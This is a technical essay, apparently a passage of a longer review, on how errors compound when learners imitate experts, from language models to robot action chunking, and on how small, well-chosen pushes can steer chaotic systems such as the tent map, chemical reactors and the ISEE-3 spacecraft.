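| Sparse: at most $R$ per run, whatever its length | $R\ln M/n$ | $TR\ln M/n$ |
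| Dense: up to 1 per step, so $R=T$ | $T\ln M/n$ | $T^2\ln M/n$ |

With dense rewards and a shared policy, the loss and the total available reward both grow in proportion to $T$, so the fraction lost stays the same. No method can improve on this in general. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner loses about $T/n$, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does and every mistake can be corrected with little loss of reward.

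### The walker, the Atari player and the brackets

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues first used two tasks that they could lengthen without making them harder. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure walks to the right by moving its joints. The expert was a small neural network that had learned to walk by trial and error. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the expert was an existing network that picks one of nine actions from the screen image. Each imitator started from random weights but had the same design as its expert, so it could in principle represent the expert exactly. The team made the experts deterministic, varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps, and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed at about 1 at every horizon.

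For a given number of demonstrations, the walker's loss was about the same at every horizon. In BeamRider it was slightly smaller at longer horizons. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because a longer demonstration contains more examples. A 500-step run has ten times as many as a 50-step run.

In two other tasks, the loss did grow with the horizon. It rose slightly in a simple driving game, where the car could not recover from a collision for the rest of the run, as on the cliff road. In the language task, a small model had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, as in ([]){}. The model earned 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise, and its loss clearly rose with the length of the string.

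Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the expert, which needs a more complex network to handle longer strings. The size of the expert's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, grew much more with length for the brackets than for the car. This is compatible with the formula, in which a more complex expert requires a larger $M$. But long texts are often harder to write than short ones, so $M$ can grow with $T$, and the formula then allows error to grow with length.

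### When every step has its own policy

Four years earlier, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) had proved a seemingly opposite result. With $|S|$ states and $n$ demonstrations, no learner can avoid a loss of about $|S|T^2/n$ in the worst case. The results differ because the expert in the 2020 paper may follow an unrelated rule at each step, so seeing what it does in a state at step 5 reveals nothing about what it would do in the same state at step 6.

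In this construction, the learner's state at each step is drawn afresh from one common state and many rare ones, each rare state having probability $1/(n+1)$. A given rare state has about a 37% chance of being absent at a given step from all $n$ demonstrations, in which case a learner that meets it at that step has to guess. The expert's action leads to another fresh draw, and any other action leads to a dead end without reward.

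*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains why the loss can grow with $T^2$. At each step the learner goes wrong with probability about $|S|/n$, and as on the cliff road, it cannot undo a mistake. Putting $e=|S|/n$ into $T^2e$ gives a loss of order $|S|T^2/n$. If the same policy applies at every step, each demonstration gives $T$ chances instead of one to see what the expert does in a state, which removes a factor of $T$.

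Asking the expert for advice does not help in this construction, because a learner in the dead end finds out nothing more. It does help a learner with separate policies when mistakes are easy to repair, and the limit for DAgger then has the recoverability number $u$ in place of $R$. Knowing how the environment responds to each action also helps, since the learner can plan its way back. The 2021 paper proves that the best possible growth is then $T^{3/2}$. The algorithm that achieves this splits the recordings into two halves. It copies the expert wherever the first half shows what to do, and elsewhere chooses actions that make its visits to states match those in the second half.

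Foster and colleagues point out that nearly all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps. A language model, for example, uses the same weights for every token. The 2020 result is no reason to expect error in such systems to grow quadratically with task length.

### Experts who act at random

A single recorded action can rule out a wrong candidate when the expert is deterministic, but an expert who acts at random takes far more data to identify, as the nearly fair coins did. Suppose an expert tosses a coin at the first step to choose between a route that pays 1 point at every later step and one that pays nothing. After 10,000 demonstrations, the share of heads in the recordings is typically off by half a percentage point. An error of that size in the learner's coin changes its average score over a 1,000-step run by about 5 points.

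With $n$ demonstrations, the loss in such a case is generally about $T/\sqrt{n}$, so $n$ must grow in proportion to $T^2$ to keep the loss below a fixed number of points. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even if it can question the expert. As a fraction of the total reward, however, the loss is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ at any horizon. A number of demonstrations proportional to $T$ is enough if the expert is deterministic and the policy is shared, or if no single choice affects the later reward by more than a fixed amount.

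### When the learner cannot represent the expert

So far, the learner's candidate policies have included the expert's. On Star Track they almost certainly did not, because each candidate steered by a weighted sum of pixel colours, and a human driver does not steer that way.

How much an imperfect fit reduces reward depends on the training loss. If the fit can be perfect, counting mistakes works as well as log-loss, because a policy that makes no mistakes at any recorded step makes none in any recorded run. If training stops short, Foster and colleagues find that an excess of $\varepsilon$ in the mistake rate can reduce reward by $RT\varepsilon$, while an excess of $\varepsilon$ in log-loss reduces it by only about $R\varepsilon$. Part of this difference arises because they average mistakes over steps but add up log-loss over the run. An excess of 0.001 nats at each of 1,000 steps adds up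 to one nat per run, which guarantees very little.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a weakness of log-loss itself. Language models learn by log-loss on the next token, so this is behaviour cloning too. Suppose two imperfect models write texts of 1,000 tokens. The first matches the expert except in one text in 10,000, where its excess log-loss is 1 nat at every token. The second has an excess of 0.00009 nats at every token of every text. The average excess per text is 0.1 nats for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so training selects the second. Yet the total variation distance from the expert's texts is at most 0.01% for the first model and can be about 17% for the second.

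Rohatgi and colleagues divide the trained policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert by that of the best candidate. With log-loss, this ratio can grow in proportion to $T$, and it has no limit if a candidate may give zero probability to something the expert does. Smoothing the probabilities and choosing carefully among several trained models reduce the ratio to roughly $T$. The researchers also prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid a factor of $T$ in the worst case. That worst case is rather special, since the best candidate's distance from the expert is only $2^{-T}$.

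The *rho-estimator* keeps the ratio constant. It compares candidates by the probabilities they give to whole runs, and limits how much any single run can count. But it requires an optimization that is impractical for large models. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can greatly reduce the ratio, even for a simple class of language models.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) instead measures the mismatch as the probability that the best candidate deviates from the expert at least once in a run, and gives a guarantee that weakens only gradually as this probability rises. For a fixed error rate per step, however, the probability rises with the horizon.

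When actions are continuous, engineers often minimize the average size of the error instead of log-loss, and the lost reward can then grow exponentially with the horizon. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that the growth can be linear instead if the environment is stable and the learner meets a smoothness condition.

### Cheaper labels and noisy experts

Foster and colleagues count demonstrations by the run. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the individual states that an expert labels, and their results favour interaction more. In their version of DAgger, the learner completes a run and the expert labels one state picked from it at random. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the learner's policy class, the loss after $N$ labels is at most about $uT\ln M/N$. For behaviour cloning, $N$ recorded steps make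 up only $N/T$ runs, so the bound is $RT\ln M/N$. If a run can earn $R = 1{,}000$ points and a mistake loses at most $u = 10$, interaction has the better guarantee as long as a label takes less effort to collect than 100 recorded steps.

The interactive method matched or beat behaviour cloning on several of four simulated walking and running tasks, each 1,000 steps long, with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Because the method needs a new run for every label, it suits settings where runs are easy to produce and the expert's time is scarce.

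Recordings may also contain the expert's mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that noise replaces the expert's action with some probability at each step, and ask how well a learner can match the noise-free expert. Noisy actions take the recorded run off course, so the learner can infer little from later steps about what the expert does without noise. With 20% noise, only about one run in 1,000 has no noisy actions in 31 steps. At that noise level, the number of recordings that behaviour cloning needs can grow exponentially, by a quarter for each additional step. If the learner instead produces its own runs and the noisy expert comments on them, the number of runs needed grows at most with the square of the horizon.

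For language models, this interactive method is called *on-policy distillation*. A student model writes, and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for each next token. Sriraman and colleagues tested it on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 with written intermediate steps. With an uncorrupted teacher, most methods worked and behaviour cloning learned fastest. They then corrupted each of the teacher's tokens with probability 20%, and once one was wrong, they corrupted every token after it. Behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions, while the team's variant reached perfect accuracy. In this variant, the student always writes its most probable next token during training, as it will in use, instead of sampling.

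On school mathematics problems, the student had 270 million parameters and its teacher had a billion, so the student probably could not represent the teacher exactly. Every interactive method beat behaviour cloning, even with a clean teacher that solved 60% of the problems. Sriraman and colleagues then made the teacher's sampling so random that it solved none. Of the five training methods they compared, only one version of their own method still taught the student to solve any problems.

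## Imitating a stable machine: how continuous actions can make error grow exponentially

The toy model of the two couriers applies to machines too. If the imitator adds a fresh error of 0.01 at each step, its deviation $x$ from the expert's path follows $x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + 0.01$. The deviation levels off near 0.1 with $a = 0.9$, but reaches about 1,378 after 100 steps with $a = 1.1$. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that even a machine with $a$ below 1 may not be safe to imitate, because an imitator reacts to the deviations it sees, and its reactions can turn a factor below 1 into one above 1.

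### Exponential stability

A machine is *exponentially stable* if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that any push of size $h$ changes the state by at most $C\rho^k h$ after $k$ further steps. This bound shrinks by a fixed percentage per step, and $C$ allows the effect of the push to grow at first before it fades. The system above with $a = 0.9$ is exponentially stable with $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$.

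The definition can apply to the machine alone, when it follows a fixed list of commands (*open-loop* stability), or to the machine together with an expert who reacts to its state (*closed-loop* stability). The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues assumes both kinds of stability. It also assumes that the expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that it takes similar actions in similar states. The imitator must also be smooth and have no memory, and any random noise it adds to its actions must not depend on the state.

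Under these conditions, there is a family of machines in which a learner can reduce its average error on the expert's own states to some small level $\varepsilon$. But for any algorithm that learns only from recordings of the expert and never tries actions on the machine, the family includes at least one machine on which the loss over $T$ steps is at least a constant times $1.05^T\varepsilon$, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy has to be. This holds even if the algorithm is given the rule for scoring the runs. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 131 at 100 steps and more than 17,000 at 200.

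### Two machines with identical recordings

At the core of the proof is a pair of machines, each with a state of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and two controls, $u$ and $v$. With the constants from the proof, machine A moves to

$$x' = 1.25x + 0.375y + u, \qquad y' = -0.375x + 0.5y + v,$$

and machine B moves to

$$x' = -0.9375x + 0.375y + u, \qquad y' = 0.5y + v.$$

Both machines are stable when left alone. In machine A, $x$ by itself would grow by 25% a step, but a large $x$ drives $y$ down, and a low $y$ pulls $x$ back.

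Each machine has its own expert, which sets $u$ so that the next $x$ is exactly zero. Under both experts, $y$ halves at each step. If a run starts with $x = 0$, $x$ stays at zero and both experts choose $u = -0.375y$ to cancel the influence of $y$. The recordings from the two machines are therefore identical and contain no example of what to do when $x$ is not zero.

An imitator that matches the recordings also has to cancel the influence of $y$. In machine A, that influence holds $x$ down, so without it any small $x$ grows by 25% a step unless the imitator also reacts to $x$. For a smooth policy near zero, reacting to $x$ amounts to adding $kx$ to $u$ for some fixed number $k$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $1.25 + k$ in machine A and by $-0.9375 + k$ in machine B. For the deviation to shrink, $k$ must lie between $-2.25$ and $-0.25$ in machine A, but between about $-0.06$ and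 $1.94$ in machine B. No value works for both, and the best compromise still lets the deviation grow by 9.4% a step, which makes it about 7,800 times as large after 100 steps. Using either expert's correction on the other machine more than doubles the deviation at every step.

Doing nothing at all would be safe on both machines, but it would contradict the recordings, in which the expert visibly reacts to $y$.

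The first small deviation arises in a separate region where half of the runs start. There, the expert has to cancel a complicated curve exactly to bring the state to zero. An imitator with finitely many examples gets the curve slightly wrong, which leaves a small $x$ that its own feedback then magnifies. This argument requires that the learner doesn't know which machine it has, since otherwise it could rule out every policy that destabilises that machine.

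### Why the log-loss guarantee does not apply

The guarantee by Foster and colleagues relies on a low probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in a run. With a deterministic expert and continuous actions, that probability is usually 1. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that estimates a curve from $n$ exact samples. The curve might give the right torque for each joint angle. The learner's typical error can be as small as $1/n$, but the probability that it gives exactly the right torque at a new angle is zero. The total variation distance therefore stays at its maximum, as it did for the imitator with a tiny fixed push, and the guarantee does not rule out losing the entire reward.

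Rounding torques to a grid makes exact agreement possible again, but it also introduces a small error at each step, which an unstable feedback loop can magnify like any other error.

The theorem describes the worst machine in a family, though, and error grows more slowly in many tasks. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues trained also had continuous actions, but its loss did not rise with the length of the run.

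### A simulation in which doing nothing wins

Simchowitz and colleagues also built a version of their machine with a four-number state and trained several imitators on 8,192 recorded runs. The expert keeps $x$ at zero, so they scored each imitator by the largest $x$ it reached in runs of up to 32 steps. Plain cloning with a squared-error loss did badly, and its score got worse during training even as its error on held-out expert data fell. Random commands and zero commands produced larger deviations at first, but the machine's stability kept these from building up, and by the end they scored better than every learned policy. The score ignored most of what the expert was doing, so this result doesn't mean that doing nothing is a good policy.

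Among the learned policies, *diffusion policies* did better than plain cloning. A diffusion policy refines random noise into an action in stages, so its randomness can differ from state to state. *Action chunking*, with chunks of either four or eight actions, improved the results further. The policy predicts a whole chunk at once and carries it out before observing the state again.

A simpler machine shows how a policy that changes over time can avoid exponential error growth. Suppose the deviation $x$ is multiplied at each step by either 1.1 or $-1.1$, and the learner doesn't know which. With any fixed linear correction, the deviation still grows by a factor of at least 1.1 per step in one of the two cases. A policy that keeps track of time can instead alternate between subtracting $1.1x$ and adding $1.1x$. One of these multiplies the size of the deviation by 2.2, but the other brings it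 to zero, where it stays.

A policy can also choose between the two corrections by tossing a coin at each step. After ten steps, there is only about one chance in a thousand that any deviation is left, but a deviation that is left has grown by a factor of about 2,700. The average deviation therefore still grows by 10% a step. For a wide class of smooth random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues could prove only a weaker limit than for simple policies, with the large errors confined to rare runs.

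### Chunking as a way to use the machine's own stability

While a chunk runs, the commands don't respond to the deviation, so a stable machine has time to damp it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that if the machine is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the error over a whole run is at most a constant times the training error, and the constant doesn't depend on the length of the run.

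The necessary chunk length is usually modest. Suppose a badly chosen reaction at the start of a chunk multiplies the deviation by 5, and the machine then shrinks it by 10% a step. After 16 steps the deviation is smaller than it was before the reaction. If the reaction multiplies it by 50 instead, the chunk must be only 38 steps long, because the necessary length grows with the logarithm of the factor. The proof also assumes that the predicted actions would stabilise some model of the machine, even a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since ordinary training doesn't enforce it.

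They tested the idea on Tool Hang, a simulated robot task that requires precise insertion, using a deterministic expert network that received the full state. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, whereas predicting long chunks but executing only the first action helped much less. This kind of robot arm suits the theory because the policy outputs only a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and damps disturbances. HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, has no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance.

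The stability that the theory needs may be uncommon even in robot arms. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action at many thousands of states in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured how the resulting gap changed over 24 steps. No more than 5.5% of states in any dataset clearly damped the error, meaning at a rate that would at least halve it over the 24 steps. Between 3% and 31% clearly amplified it. At most states, the gap changed too little or too irregularly to count as either.

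Growth looks far more common over a window of only 8 steps. For a simple lifting task, the share of amplifying states in the demonstrations rises from 21% to 70%. The gap typically widens in the first few steps and then levels off. Exponential stability allows early growth but requires the gap to shrink afterwards, which mostly didn't happen in these tasks. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step rarely made the gap shrink either. But each test followed a single error, so the results don't show how repeated errors add up.

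### Spread-out demonstrations and deliberate noise

The recordings from machines A and B can't be used to tell them apart because $x$ is always zero in them. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are instead spread out in every direction. The error over a run is then roughly proportional to the training error times the number of steps. This holds even if the machine is unstable on its own, as long as the expert stabilises it.

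Without such a spread, exponential error can be unavoidable when the machine is unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which the error doubles at every step, up to a ceiling, for any learner that has only recordings of the expert, even if it uses memory, randomness or abrupt switching. The number of state dimensions this requires grows only with the logarithm of the run's length.

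Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the recordings by adding random pushes to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, while recording the action that the expert intended. The pushes move the machine off its usual path, so the recordings also contain the expert's corrections, as ALVINN's shifted images did. The examples vary most in the directions in which a push grows most, which is where the data matters most. If half of the runs are left undisturbed, and the machine and the policies are smooth, the error is again guaranteed to be at most proportional to the training error times the number of steps.

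Disturbing the expert's actions during data collection worked about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, even though the expert supplied all its data in advance and never saw the learner's mistakes. The learner failed badly when the data recorded the disturbed actions instead of the ones the expert intended. Training only on disturbed runs also leaves an error that more data cannot remove, because the disturbances shift the expert's path.

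Training on the learner's own runs also works for systems very different from robots. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) applies DAgger-style training to a controller that must keep a simulated cloud of charged particles stable while observing only part of the cloud's state. If the controller meets a regularity condition and its error is small along its own trajectories, the paper's bound on the error grows polynomially with time instead of exponentially.

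### Why chunking helps robots in practice

Nearly all large robot policies now use action chunking, but its success doesn't prove that it works by preventing exponential error growth. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with *delayed* policies. A delayed policy chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on what the camera showed several steps earlier. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so if chunking helped by making fewer decisions, a delay shouldn't help.

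| Success rate | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to earlier states, which have had less time to drift and so resemble the training data more. They prove that, for smooth machines that need not be stable, the error of an ordinary policy can grow as $2^T$ over $T$ steps. With chunks or a delay of $k$ steps, the limit is about $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For 100 steps and $k = 10$, the growth factor falls from about $10^{30}$ to about $3 \times 10^{10}$, which is still too large to be much use as a guarantee.

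On Tool Hang, a fixed delay did not perform as well as chunking, but picking a delay at random for each action performed almost as well. On three tasks with a real robot arm, random delays matched or beat chunking. Lazzati and colleagues compare this to averaging over several models, because each delay uses a separately learned link between what the robot saw and what the person did.

Human demonstrators are another part of the explanation. A person opening a drawer may pause at the handle for several steps before pulling. A policy that receives only the current image has no information about how long the pause has lasted, but a chunk can contain the whole pause. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) that this is the main reason for long chunks. When they replaced the demonstrators in four simulated tasks with programs that react only to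 the current state, choosing a new action at every step generally worked best. It also worked best once they gave the policy a long enough memory. In a furniture-assembly task, the type of demonstrator affected the best chunk length much more than extra training meant to reduce compounding error did.

This cannot easily explain the Tool Hang results of Zhang and colleagues, whose expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small number of demonstrations exaggerated compounding error there. They add that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and that keeping only its successful runs could make the recorded behaviour depend on the past. Across the 90 Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between their measure of dependence on the past and the gain from chunking. So chunking probably helps for several reasons, and compounding error matters more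 when data are scarce.

### Small changes in training, large changes in performance

A tiny change to a policy may be enough to make its feedback amplify deviations instead of damping them. Suppose one version of a network multiplies deviations by 0.99 at each step and another by 1.01. Their actions in any one state are nearly the same, but over 1,000 steps the first shrinks a deviation to almost nothing and the second makes it about 21,000 times as large.

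Block, Foster and colleagues (*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, 2023) found this kind of sensitivity in Walker2d, the simulated walker. They made imitation as easy as they could, with a deterministic expert, 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, and an imitator that could represent the expert. During training, the error on held-out expert data fell smoothly, but the reward over full runs fluctuated sharply, even between consecutive network updates. When they moved the weights of a good policy by small steps in two directions, the error changed almost linearly, while the reward jumped with no visible pattern.

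Training computes each update from a small random batch of examples, so the weights never settle completely. Block and colleagues traced the swings to this jitter, which the walker's feedback loop amplifies. Unlimited fresh demonstrations, larger networks and standard regularisation did not remove the swings. Larger batches and a rapidly shrinking step size reduced them but slowed training considerably. Using a running average of the weights from recent updates worked best, reducing the swings in every setup they tried and never hurting performance.

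Low error on the expert's data is therefore a poor guide for choosing among saved versions of a policy, and only full runs show which version is good. Block and colleagues saw a similar effect in a 270-million-parameter language model they trained on children's stories. They took versions of the model that were only a few updates apart, gave each the same opening about a boy and his dog who find a ball, and always chose the most probable next word. In some of the resulting stories the boy and the dog fight over the ball, and in others they share it and a girl joins them.

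## Steering chaotic systems with very small pushes

In a chaotic system, small differences grow even without imitation, because the system amplifies them. The reference here is the undisturbed system, and the agent is a controller that occasionally gives it a tiny push. Such pushes make the distant future unpredictable, but around 1990 physicists showed that a controller can also steer the system by choosing them well.

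### Sensitive dependence and the Lyapunov exponent

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, asked whether precise weather forecasts could ever reach far into the future. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied three equations for a layer of fluid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top:

$$X' = -10X + 10Y, \qquad Y' = -XZ + 28X - Y, \qquad Z' = XY - \tfrac{8}{3}Z.$$

A prime stands for a rate of change. $X$ is the strength of the circulation, and its sign gives the direction. $Y$ is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and $Z$ is how far the temperature departs from an even gradient between bottom and top. The equations contain no randomness, yet in Lorenz's computer runs the fluid kept reversing direction at irregular intervals and never settled into a repeating pattern.

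Lorenz also gave a general argument that irregular systems are sensitive to small differences. A system that stays within fixed bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If nearby states stayed close together, the system would then keep repeating its past. So if it never repeats itself, even after any start-up effects have died away, some nearby states must move apart. Two states of the atmosphere that differ by less than anyone can measure may therefore develop into quite different weather. The argument doesn't establish how long this takes, and Lorenz thought it could be a few days or a few centuries.

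In the computer runs, each peak of $Z$ almost determined the next one. Lorenz idealised this relation as a rule for a single number $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 2x \ \text{ if } x < \tfrac12, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = 2 - 2x \ \text{ if } x > \tfrac12.$$

Mathematicians call this rule the tent map, after the shape of its graph. It doubles the gap between two nearby values at every step. A gap of one millionth grows by a factor of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, in 20 steps, and is then as wide as the whole range.

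The *Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda$ is the average rate of this growth, and it is positive in a chaotic system. A small gap $\delta$ becomes about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after $t$ steps, so it reaches full size after roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps. The growth formula no longer applies after that, because two states can't be further apart than the range allows. For the tent map, $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per step, so making the initial gap a thousand times smaller delays full size by only about ten steps.

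### Random nudges and chosen nudges

When the surroundings neither damped nor amplified the gap between the two couriers, random pushes mostly cancelled, while pushes in one direction added up. In the tent map, random pushes hardly cancel, because the effect of the first push doubles so many times that it exceeds the effect of all the later ones together. Random pushes therefore carry the system as far from its original path as chosen ones do, but only chosen pushes steer it to a particular place.

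Suppose the system starts at 0.3. Left alone, it moves to 0.6, then to 0.8, and then alternates between 0.4 and 0.8, so it is at 0.8 after 20 steps. With a random nudge of up to one millionth at the start, the state after 20 steps is roughly equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance of landing in any given interval of width 0.001 is about 0.1%. A typical undisturbed run also spreads its time roughly evenly between 0 and 1.

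A controller who knows the rule and the starting point can do much better. Any change at the start is multiplied by 1,048,576 after 20 steps. To finish at 0.55 instead of 0.8, the controller has to move the final state by $-0.25$, which takes a nudge of $-0.25/1{,}048{,}576$, or about $-0.24$ millionths.

| Desired state after 20 steps | Nudge at the start, in millionths |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.668 |
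| 0.55 | −0.238 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.095 |

A nudge between $-0.77$ and $+0.20$ millionths can steer the system to any state from 0 to 1. No single nudge in the table looks different from a random one. An observer could recognise the steering only from where the runs end up, or by checking the nudges against the map.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes the first widely used method of controlling chaotic systems. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating paths within its ordinary range of states. All of them are unstable, so the system follows one for a short while and then leaves it. The controller picks a path with desirable properties, waits until the system comes near it on its own, and then makes a small adjustment at each step to keep the system there.

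*The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) explains the method with the logistic map, $x_{\text{next}} = rx(1-x)$, which is chaotic at $r = 3.8$. If $x$ is 0.7368, it stays there, but if it is 0.001 too high, it will be 0.0018 too low one step later, and the error keeps growing. The controller can prevent this by raising $r$ to 3.8093 for one step, a change of a quarter of a percent, which brings $x$ back almost exactly to 0.7368.

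Smaller pushes mean a longer wait, because the system must come closer to the chosen path before they suffice. In the logistic map, halving the largest allowed push doubles the average wait. Ott and his co-authors tested their method on the Hénon map, a chaotic rule that repeatedly updates two numbers, using 128 random starting points for each size of push. The waits roughly matched their formula, which predicts that pushes a tenth as large take about 15 times as long a wait. When they added random noise, the system was occasionally knocked off the chosen path, and the controller had to wait for it to return.

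Experimenters have since used the method on vibrating metal ribbons, lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue. Ott (2006), in an encyclopedia article also called *Controlling Chaos*, gives the example of a chemical reactor whose output varies chaotically. Its long-run average output is a weighted average over the unstable repeating paths, so some of these paths must have above-average output. Slight adjustments to one inlet valve could hold the reactor on such a path and raise production.

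### Reaching a target quickly

Waiting for a system to come near the desired state is impractical when it rarely does. Later in 1990, the same group of physicists at the University of Maryland introduced *targeting*, which uses small pushes to bring the system to that state.

Macau and Grebogi (2008), in a handbook chapter, describe a general version that works from both ends:

1. Take all the states that a small push could produce now. They form a short line.
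2. Calculate where each point of this line will be after one step, two steps and so on. The line stretches and folds until it runs through much of the system's range.
3. Take a small region around the target and calculate backwards which earlier states lead into it. This region also stretches.
4. Stop when the line and the region cross. The crossing point lies on a path from the present to the target, and tracing it back to the start shows which push to give.

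A second stage shortens the path by cutting out loops. If the path returns close to an earlier state, another small push can skip the steps in between.

Small pushes can greatly shorten the time a chaotic system takes to reach a target. In *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), one example took about 10 units of time with targeting, compared with $10^{10}$ without control. Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) steered a simulated mechanical system with four variables to a small target in about 35 steps, compared with roughly $10^{11}$ without control. The average time without control grows as a power of 1/width, where width is the target's width. If the system's states fill a two-dimensional region, a target a tenth as wide takes about 100 times as long to reach. With targeting, the time typically grows only with the logarithm of 1/width, so each tenfold reduction in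 width adds a fixed number of steps.

These comparisons come from computer models in which the controller is given the system's rules. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found that a simple version of targeting, for systems close to a one-dimensional map, still works when there is noise. The same year, Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues reported the first targeting experiment on a physical system.

### The spacecraft that went to a comet

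Space engineers had already used this kind of sensitivity in the early 1980s. The ISEE-3 spacecraft, launched in 1978 to study the solar wind, circled a point between the Earth and the Sun where their combined gravity lets a craft keep pace with the Earth. It completed its main mission in 1981 with a little fuel left. NASA then accepted Robert Farquhar's proposal to send it to Comet Giacobini-Zinner, which would have been expensive to reach with a new launch.

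The spacecraft left its orbit on 10 June 1982. According to *Alternative gravity-assist sequences for the ISEE-3 escape trajectory*, it passed the Moon five times on the way out. How much the Moon's gravity bends a spacecraft's path depends on how close the spacecraft comes, so a slight change in the approach can lead to a very different path afterwards. On the last pass, on 22 December 1983, the craft came within about 120 kilometres of the surface, and the Moon's gravity sent it out of the Earth–Moon system. It reached the comet on 11 September 1985.

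eoPortal's *ISEE-3* describes the engine burns as small, and gravity provided the final escape. Counts of the burns differ. *ISEE 3*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives 15, and HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* gives 37. The planners placed burns where the craft was closest to the Earth, to save fuel.

Steering this way required precise tracking. *Trajectory determination support and analysis for ISEE-3 from halo orbit to escape* (1984) reports that ground stations determined the craft's position to within 0.1 to 10 kilometres and its speed to within 0.3 to 2 centimetres per second. Even if gravity did not amplify it, a speed error of 1 centimetre per second would produce a position error of 26 kilometres in 30 days, which is large for a pass 120 kilometres above the Moon.

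Ott considers the craft's chaotic motion between the Earth and the Moon essential to the mission's success. The method has since become more systematic. Bollt (1995), in *Controlling Chaos, Targeting, and Transport*, calculated a chaotic route from Earth orbit to lunar orbit that needs 38% less total change in speed than a comparable standard transfer.

### What the controller has to know

Spaceflight is unusually well suited to this kind of control because the laws of gravity are accurate and there is little noise. In general, the sensitivity that lets a small push have a large effect also magnifies the controller's mistakes. In the tent map, a controller who misjudges the starting state by one ten-millionth misses the target by about 0.1 after 20 steps. Choosing a push for its effect at a distant time requires a forecast for that time, and that forecast becomes unreliable as quickly as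 any other.

By measuring the state often, a controller can steer a chaotic system for far longer than it could predict the system's path from the start. If errors double at each step, and the controller measures the state to within one ten-millionth every five steps and corrects the course each time, an error can grow only 32-fold between corrections, to about three millionths. The corrections are also only a few millionths in size.

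Measurements can also replace much of the model. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke designed their method for systems with unknown equations, so the controller uses recordings to learn how the system behaves near the chosen path. Targeting requires knowing how the system behaves over a wider region. Bollt had moderate success in steering a two-variable map from recorded data alone, but warns that the computer memory needed becomes a serious obstacle as the number of variables grows.

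ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) describes how two Japanese scientists used tiny perturbations to keep a toy model of the atmosphere in one of its two regimes. Steering the real weather is much harder than steering a spacecraft, because the atmosphere has vastly more variables than the toy model and nobody measures most of them.

### Ordinary states in an extraordinary order

Sensitivity alone does not produce unprecedented states. Lorenz's fluid moves irregularly but never leaves a bounded region. Physicists call the set of states in which such a system settles its *attractor*. When Boccaletti and colleagues write that a well-chosen push can direct a system wherever one wants, they mean anywhere within the attractor. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke likewise say that they use existing paths and do not expect small pushes to create very different ones.

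A long run can still be unprecedented even if each of its states is ordinary. In the tent map, the value 2/3 maps to itself. An undisturbed system often passes within 0.01 of this value, but the chance that it stays that close for the next 100 steps is less than one in $10^{30}$, because any deviation doubles at each step. A controller can keep the system near 2/3 indefinitely with one push of at most 0.01 and tiny corrections afterwards. The long-run average of $x$ is then 0.67 instead of the usual 0.5. If the harm or benefit of a process depends on its average, as with the chemical reactor, keeping each state within the usual range gives little protection.

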